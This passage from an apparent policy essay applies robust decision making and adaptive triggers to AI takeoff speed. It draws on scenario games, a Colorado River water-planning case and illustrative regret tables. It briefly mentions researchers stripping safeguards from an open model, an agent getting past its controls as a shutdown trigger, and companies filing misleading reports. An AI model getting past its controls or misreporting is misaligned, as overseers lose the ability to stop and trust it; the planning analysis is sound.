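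Plateau describes what could go wrong if progress is slow. A data shortage holds AI back, investors lose interest, and by 2027 most people care more about products than about new capabilities. In one ending, the slowdown gives society time to adapt, and large organisations strengthen their defences. In the other, one company makes an unexpected advance, which policymakers dismiss as an isolated success. Another company matches it four months later with a model anyone can download. A group of researchers removes its safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions that spread online to attack businesses and local governments. Years of slow progress have left governments less prepared for a sudden advance, and they ban the publication of such powerful models only after the attacks.

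CFG left out both ends of the range. It considered a jump from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month, but did not make this one of the nine factors because the main expected effect was a higher chance of misalignment. That overlooks the effect on response time, which is why most of the plans above fail in the fast case. No scenario contains a ten-year takeoff either, since Plateau ends in 2029 before takeoff has begun. Part of Plateau is also out of date, because it has progress stalling by late 2026.

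The scenarios can still help find measures that work at several speeds. CFG's *AI preparedness* recommends policies for Europe that should be useful whatever happens, such as hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. The officials in the three European games could have benefited from such experts in their first round.

### How far to trust the results

The games show little about how long people would take to recognise that takeoff had begun. In the AI Futures Project's games, every player knows from the start that AI has automated coding. RAND's players learn about the crisis from an expert briefing. The European officials' debate over what counted as an emergency is the closest evidence, but it was about cyberattacks.

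Games also compress time. If a half-hour round stands for three months, METR's twelve-week study of Anthropic fits into a single round, and a player can order it in one sentence. Such a game can test whether people choose to investigate, but it can't measure how long the investigation takes. The facilitator also has to judge on the spot whether an unusual move would work. Nobody can play a superintelligence realistically, as Adler concedes about his own plans.

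In other ways, players have it easier than real officials. They know that something will happen, have set aside time for it and face no consequences if they overreact. Real warnings would arrive among false alarms and other work. Smith and colleagues also chose many of their players for their experience or interest in AI policy.

Failures in games are more convincing than successes. If experienced officials with an expert briefing and no distractions cannot find a way to shut down infected machines, a surprised government would probably do no better. Some agency may have a plan the players did not know about, but a government can check that with a few phone calls. Games are a good way to find problems such as a power that nobody has, a company that nobody knows how to contact, or an approval that would come too late.

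Scenario exercises cannot provide probabilities. Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Most of the AI Futures Project's games end with superintelligence partly because they begin a few months before it is due. CFG assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, and it left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policymakers. The number of bad endings therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely they are.

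Adding detail to a written scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all of them happen is about 12%. A reader who finds every step believable could easily expect the whole story to come true.

The exercises give good reason to agree on shutdown powers and emergency triggers, and to establish contacts with companies, before a fast takeoff begins. Organisers could learn more by running the same crisis at two speeds with similar players, without announcing when takeoff starts. Even then, the exercises would cover only a handful of possible futures, while a computer can generate thousands.

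A slow takeoff is harder to simulate. Its main danger is that people lose interest, change jobs or weaken the rules over ten years, and players who came for an afternoon's crisis exercise will not do that. A game could skip several years between rounds and replace some players each time, so that newcomers had to decide whether to keep promises they had not made. For now, real events, such as Anthropic's decision after 29 months to drop its promise to pause, are better evidence about a slow takeoff than any of these exercises.

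## Choosing a plan when the speed is unknown

Governments and companies have to choose a plan before they know how long takeoff will last. The usual method is to estimate how likely each future is, score every plan in every future, and pick the plan with the highest average score, weighted by likelihood. This works for car insurance because insurers can estimate the rate of future accidents from past ones, but there have been no takeoffs from which to estimate how likely each speed is.

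Experts disagree about how research works as well as about the probabilities. In Davidson's toy model, software improvements can speed up research without more chips. Narayanan expects human judgement to limit the pace no matter how many tasks AI takes over. An average of these two models would not describe either view accurately. Experts also disagree about how much benefit from AI the world should give up to lower the risk of catastrophe.

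Decision researchers call this deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes it as a situation where the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related.

### Testing plans instead of predicting the future

Robust decision making grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In April 1982 a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had just occupied. Sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to predict the outcome with their combat models. The modellers declined, saying the models provided insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what use the insight was if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

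Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND later found a use for such models, which was to find out where a plan breaks. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous, and that analysts should aim for better decisions instead. For an AI safety plan, the method would work like this:

1. List the uncertainties that planners cannot control, such as the return on research effort or how fast companies buy chips.
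2. List the policy options, such as a compute cap or a treaty.
3. Write down how actions lead to outcomes, usually as a computer model. If experts disagree about this, use several models.
4. Choose measures of success, such as the risk of catastrophe and the benefits lost through delay.
5. Run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures that combine the uncertainties in different ways.
6. Find the conditions that separate the failures from the successes. Software can search for a short description, such as "the plan fails if takeoff lasts less than four months and inspectors need more than six weeks".
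7. Repair the plan, or add a new one, and test again.

RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes choosing a plan as a cycle that continues until decision-makers settle on a robust one, which does acceptably across many futures even if it is the best in none. People who disagree about the future can still use the results. Kokotajlo and Narayanan could both accept that a plan fails if takeoff lasts less than four months, without agreeing on how likely such a fast takeoff is.

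### Plans that change course on a signal

A plan can also become more robust by changing as events unfold. Researchers in the Netherlands developed a method called adaptive pathways after new national climate scenarios came out in 2006 and the government had to update every plan that relied on the old ones. They began to ask how much change a measure could withstand before it failed. For example, a dike might be high enough for one metre of sea level rise. A new climate forecast changes only the date on which that dike is expected to become too low.

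The planners then decide what to do when each measure reaches its limit. They choose a signpost to monitor and a trigger, the value at which the next action starts. The trigger has to come early enough for people to finish the action before the limit is reached. For example, a dike might protect against a sea level rise of one metre, and a higher dike might take 15 years to build. Work on the higher dike then has to start when the sea has risen 85 centimetres if it is rising one centimetre a year, or 70 centimetres if it is rising two.

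A good signpost gives early warning with few false alarms. Disasters make poor signposts because they are too rare to reveal a trend, so a plan for AI should not wait for a catastrophe. The measured speed of research is more useful, although METR's study showed how uncertain that measurement can be.

### Fourteen years on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. In 2012 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs its largest dams, worked with seven states to test the river's management in 23,508 futures. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, a large reservoir, above 1,000 feet. Under the existing rules this was at risk if two things happened together: the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year, and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough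 water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

The analysts then tested packages of measures, including conservation, water recycling and desalination. A simulated manager added the next measure whenever reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a set value. In follow-up work, these adaptive strategies did reasonably well in both dry and wet futures, while keeping the existing rules did badly in dry ones and building everything at once did badly in wet ones. Adding measures earlier prevented more failures but could cost more. The study found that aggressive measures could reduce the river's vulnerabilities by perhaps 50%, according to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *New generation water planners confronts change along Colorado River*. In many of the driest futures, none of the packages was enough.

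The bureau used the method again to replace operating rules that expire in 2026. CRWUA's *Looking Beyond Risk* (2021), a presentation for the river's water users, explains the change. Planners used to ask how likely Lake Powell, the other large reservoir, was to fall below 3,490 feet, but the answer could change quickly and depended heavily on assumptions about the weather and water use. The presentation recommends asking instead which conditions would make the lake fall that far.

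For the new rules, the Bureau of Reclamation combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels, giving 1,200 futures for each option. According to its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an option called Supply Driven would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year for ten years. The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so the option would probably fail if the recent past repeated itself, and people can agree on that without accepting a particular climate forecast.

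The political results were less impressive. After about four years of talks, the seven states had not agreed on long-term rules, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). So the federal government chose a ten-year framework with fixed outer limits, such as cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet in the lower basin. Officials will issue new rules within these limits about every two years (Interior Department, *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, 2026).

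The Interior Department (2026) issued the first set on 21 August, for 2027 and 2028. Western Water's *The Decision* (2026) reports that Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000, and that both reservoirs had recently dropped to record lows. Greenberg Traurig's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) reports that opponents went to court immediately.

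The 2012 study identified the danger correctly. The drought it warned about was beginning as it came out, yet 14 years later the reservoirs were at record lows and the states were still arguing over who should use less water. A trigger achieves nothing unless someone has the authority to act on it and is willing to do so. In a one-year takeoff, governments would have far less time to settle this.

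### What people have tried for AI

There are proposals to apply robust decision making to AI, but apparently no full study yet. One proposal is to simulate companies, governments and users as separate agents that follow their own rules. Another is to build an open-source model that generates tens of thousands of futures and that think tanks could adapt to test their own policies. The Centre for Future Generations did part of this work with its 512 combinations of answers, but it used them to choose a few stories and did not test plans against them.

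Much of the material for a first study already exists. Gan's economic model and the AI Futures Project's takeoff model could each supply a version of the causal relations. Using both would matter because think tanks that all relied on one model would share its mistakes. Secrecy is a harder problem because the best signposts are inside the companies. If outsiders see them late, a trigger may go off only when it is already time to act.

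### Three plans in three futures

The illustrative scores below show how the comparison works. Each score is out of 100 and counts both safety and the benefits lost through delay. The number in brackets is the plan's regret, which is how far it scores below the best plan in the table for that future.

| Plan | Slow case | Middle case | Fast case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds alone | 85 (0) | 50 (30) | 15 (15) | 30 |
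| Thresholds with a compute cap | 75 (10) | 65 (15) | 30 (0) | 15 |
| International halt that lets compute grow | 70 (15) | 80 (0) | 10 (20) | 20 |

Thresholds alone do best in the slow case, because people have time to respond and lose few of the benefits. The halt does best in the middle case. It does worst in the fast case, because the extra chips would make takeoff even faster if the agreement broke down. The cap does best only in the fast case, but its largest regret is 15, so by this measure it is the most robust of the three.

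Someone who trusts a forecast would instead calculate each plan's expected score by multiplying its score in each future by the probability of that future and adding up the results. The next table does this for two forecasts.

| Plan | Slow 20%, middle 70%, fast 10% | Slow 80%, middle 10%, fast 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds alone | 53.5 | 74.5 |
| Thresholds with a compute cap | 63.5 | 69.5 |
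| International halt that lets compute grow | 71 | 65 |

The halt does best under the first forecast, and thresholds alone do best under the second. The cap comes second under both, falling 7.5 points short of the best plan under the first forecast and 5 points short under the second. The halt falls 9.5 points short under the second forecast, and thresholds alone fall 17.5 points short under the first. The cap is therefore a reasonable compromise for two groups who disagree about the forecast and cannot persuade each other.

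Analysts can also try every possible set of probabilities. If each set counts equally, the cap has the highest expected score in 53% of them, the halt in 31% and thresholds alone in 15%.

A plan can have low regret and still be unsafe. The cap has no regret in the fast case only because the other plans are worse, and its score of 30 is still poor. Analysts would therefore look for another option that works within a few weeks, such as an automatic halt already in force when takeoff begins.

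### An adaptive plan for takeoff

An adaptive plan that switched perfectly between the three plans in the example would score 85, 80 and 30, the best result in each case. In practice, people would be late to recognise which case they were in, or would never recognise it, so it matters which plan they start with.

Suppose a government can start with thresholds alone or with both thresholds and the cap. If it starts without the cap and never adds it, it loses 15 points in each of the middle and fast cases. If it starts with the cap and never removes it, it loses 10 points in the slow case. On these scores, it is better to start with the stricter plan and loosen it if takeoff turns out to be slow.

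The government would begin with a 15% compute cap and independently checked compute logs. Evaluators inside the companies would report the speed of research every month. Companies would install automatic stops, and a law would authorise all the later steps in advance. The government would start working on how to verify a treaty, because that work takes too long to begin after a trigger is met. The triggers and times below are assumptions, meant to show how much detail such a plan needs.

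| Signpost | Trigger | Prepared action | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up | 3 times the 2025 pace | Halve the cap to 7.5% and start a 60-day waiting period | Two months |
| Research speed-up | 6 times the 2025 pace | Stop training at each capability threshold until outside reviewers approve | Two months |
| Research speed-up | Below 1.5 times for four quarters in a row | Raise the cap to 30% and end any waiting period | Three months |
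| Monthly report on research speed | One week overdue | Stop frontier training until the report arrives | One day |
| Security of models in training | An agent gets past its controls | Stop every job that runs the model | Under a minute if automatic, hours if not |
| Foreign competitors | A competitor's best model draws level | Raise the cap until research compute matches the competitor's | Two weeks |

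The first two triggers come from the same reasoning as the dike. If an action takes L months, the speed-up doubles every D months, and the action has to be complete by the time the speed-up reaches P, the trigger should be P divided by 2^(L/D). In the table, L is two months, one to measure the speed-up and one to carry out the action. If the speed-up doubles every three months, an action that must be complete at 5 times the 2025 pace has to start at about 3 times that pace, and one that must be complete at 10 times has to start at about 6 times.

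Assuming a doubling every three months is cautious but not extreme. Anthropic's published estimates rose in autumn 2026 at a rate that would double the speed-up in about four months. If treaty verification takes two years and has to be ready when the speed-up reaches 10 times, the formula gives a trigger of 0.04 times, far below even the 2025 pace. No measurement of speed could have given enough warning, so the work has to start immediately.

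The plan would distort its main signpost, the measured pace of research. By Gan's square-root rule, the 15% cap would roughly halve that pace, so if evaluators measured a pace of 1.5 times under the cap, the speed-up without it would be about 3 times. Evaluators would have to correct for this, or the government might loosen the cap when it should tighten it. The first three triggers in the table therefore use the corrected figure.

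Measurement error would also cause false alarms. With a margin of error as wide as METR's, an estimate of 3 could easily come from a true speed-up of 2. A false alarm at the first trigger would waste some research time, and the government could reverse the step after a few more reports. A false alarm at the second trigger would do more damage, so officials might want two separate measurements before acting on it.

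Triggers can also conflict. If a Chinese company caught up while research was running at six times the 2025 pace, one row of the table would require the US government to stop training and another would require it to speed training up. The plan would have to specify in advance which rule takes priority. An agreement that made both countries stop would remove the conflict, which is another reason to start work on verification early.

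In the fast case, the monthly reports would come too late, because takeoff could begin just after one report and be nearly over by the next. An action that takes two months would be useless. Only the measures already in force and the automatic stops would help. Treating an overdue report as a danger sign would give companies a reason to report on time, but they could still submit misleading reports.

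### The choice of futures

Critics of robust decision making can object that the choice of futures determines which plan wins. Adding a fourth future, in which AI progress stalls before takeoff, can easily overturn the result of the worked example. If thresholds alone score 90 in that future, the cap 55 and the halt 40, the cap's largest regret rises to 35 and the halt's to 50. Thresholds alone still have a largest regret of 30, so they become the most robust plan.

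Which plan looks best also depends on the measure used. The Bureau of Reclamation ranks options by the share of futures in which they meet a goal. If the goal in the original example were a score of at least 70, the halt would succeed in two of the three futures and each of the other plans in only one. Including more slow futures would raise the success rate of all three plans without making any of them better.

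Analysts can reduce this problem by letting opponents add futures and by searching for futures that contradict their own conclusions. In an early study of climate policy, RAND researchers compared carbon taxes alone with a mix of taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures. A computer then searched for other plausible futures that would overturn the result. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. Such a search can find only futures that the model can represent, so it would miss a new kind of AI that nobody had thought to include.

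It also helps to report the conditions under which a plan fails instead of counting the futures in which it succeeds. Adding a hundred wet futures would change the count, but not the level of drought at which Lake Powell gets too low. In the example with the stalled future, the cap does badly because it stays in force after the danger has faded. Planners can fix that with a rule for loosening the cap, such as the one in the adaptive plan.

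### Whether regret should ignore probability

Minimising the largest regret gives an unlikely future the same weight as a likely one, so a planner could end up preparing for an absurd future just because the plans differed greatly in it. In the worked example, with a 10% probability of the fast case, the cap has the highest expected score only if the probability of the slow case is between about 58% and 60%. Almost anyone who was sure of the 10% would therefore choose a different plan.

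If the fast case has a 20% probability, the range widens to slow-case probabilities between 40% and 60%. If the fast case has a probability above about 43%, the cap always has the highest expected score. The argument for the cap therefore depends on giving a fast takeoff a substantial probability or on distrusting precise probabilities.

Planners have good reason to distrust these probabilities. Kokotajlo's forecast for the superhuman AI researcher moved at least a year earlier in less than three months of 2026. A law that took a year to pass could rest on a forecast that its author had abandoned. Still, planners should not discard the probabilities. They can calculate the point at which the choice between plans changes, as above, and then ask whether the evidence is good enough to show which side of that point the world is on. If it is, they should follow the forecast. Otherwise, comparing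 the plans by regret is a sensible way to choose.

### Planning for the worlds one can influence

A safety researcher with one year to work may not do the most good by preparing for the most likely takeoff speed. There may be little anyone can do in a very fast takeoff, and in a slow one, other people will have years to do the same work later, with better evidence.

Suppose a year of preparation would improve the outcome by 2 points in the slow case, 12 in the middle case and 4 in the fast case. Suppose also that the researcher gives these cases probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. The expected gain is 0.6 points from the slow case, 2.4 from the middle case and 2 from the fast case. The researcher should therefore prepare mainly for the middle case, even though it is the least likely of the three.

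This argument is sound if the estimates of influence are right, but those estimates are at least as uncertain as the probabilities, and people can easily skew them to suit themselves. An expert on treaties has an obvious reason to believe that takeoff will leave time to negotiate one. The fast case may look hopeless partly because few people have prepared for it. The first reliable automatic stop could do more good than the hundredth paper on how to run a year of inspections. In the worked example, adding a cap to the thresholds gains 15 points in the fast case, the same as in the middle case.

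Regret already partly accounts for influence. If every plan scored 10 in the fast case, every plan would have zero regret there, and the fast case would not affect the choice. The fast case matters in the example because the plans' scores there differ by up to 20 points.

The argument works better for dividing up research than for choosing laws. If a researcher prepares for a one-year takeoff and it lasts five weeks, the work may be wasted, but it probably does no harm. If a government adopts the halt because it expects a one-year takeoff, the halt applies whatever the speed turns out to be, including the fast case, where it scores worst of the three. Researchers can therefore specialise in the worlds they think they can influence, as long as others cover the rest, but a government has to check how its plan would do in all of them.
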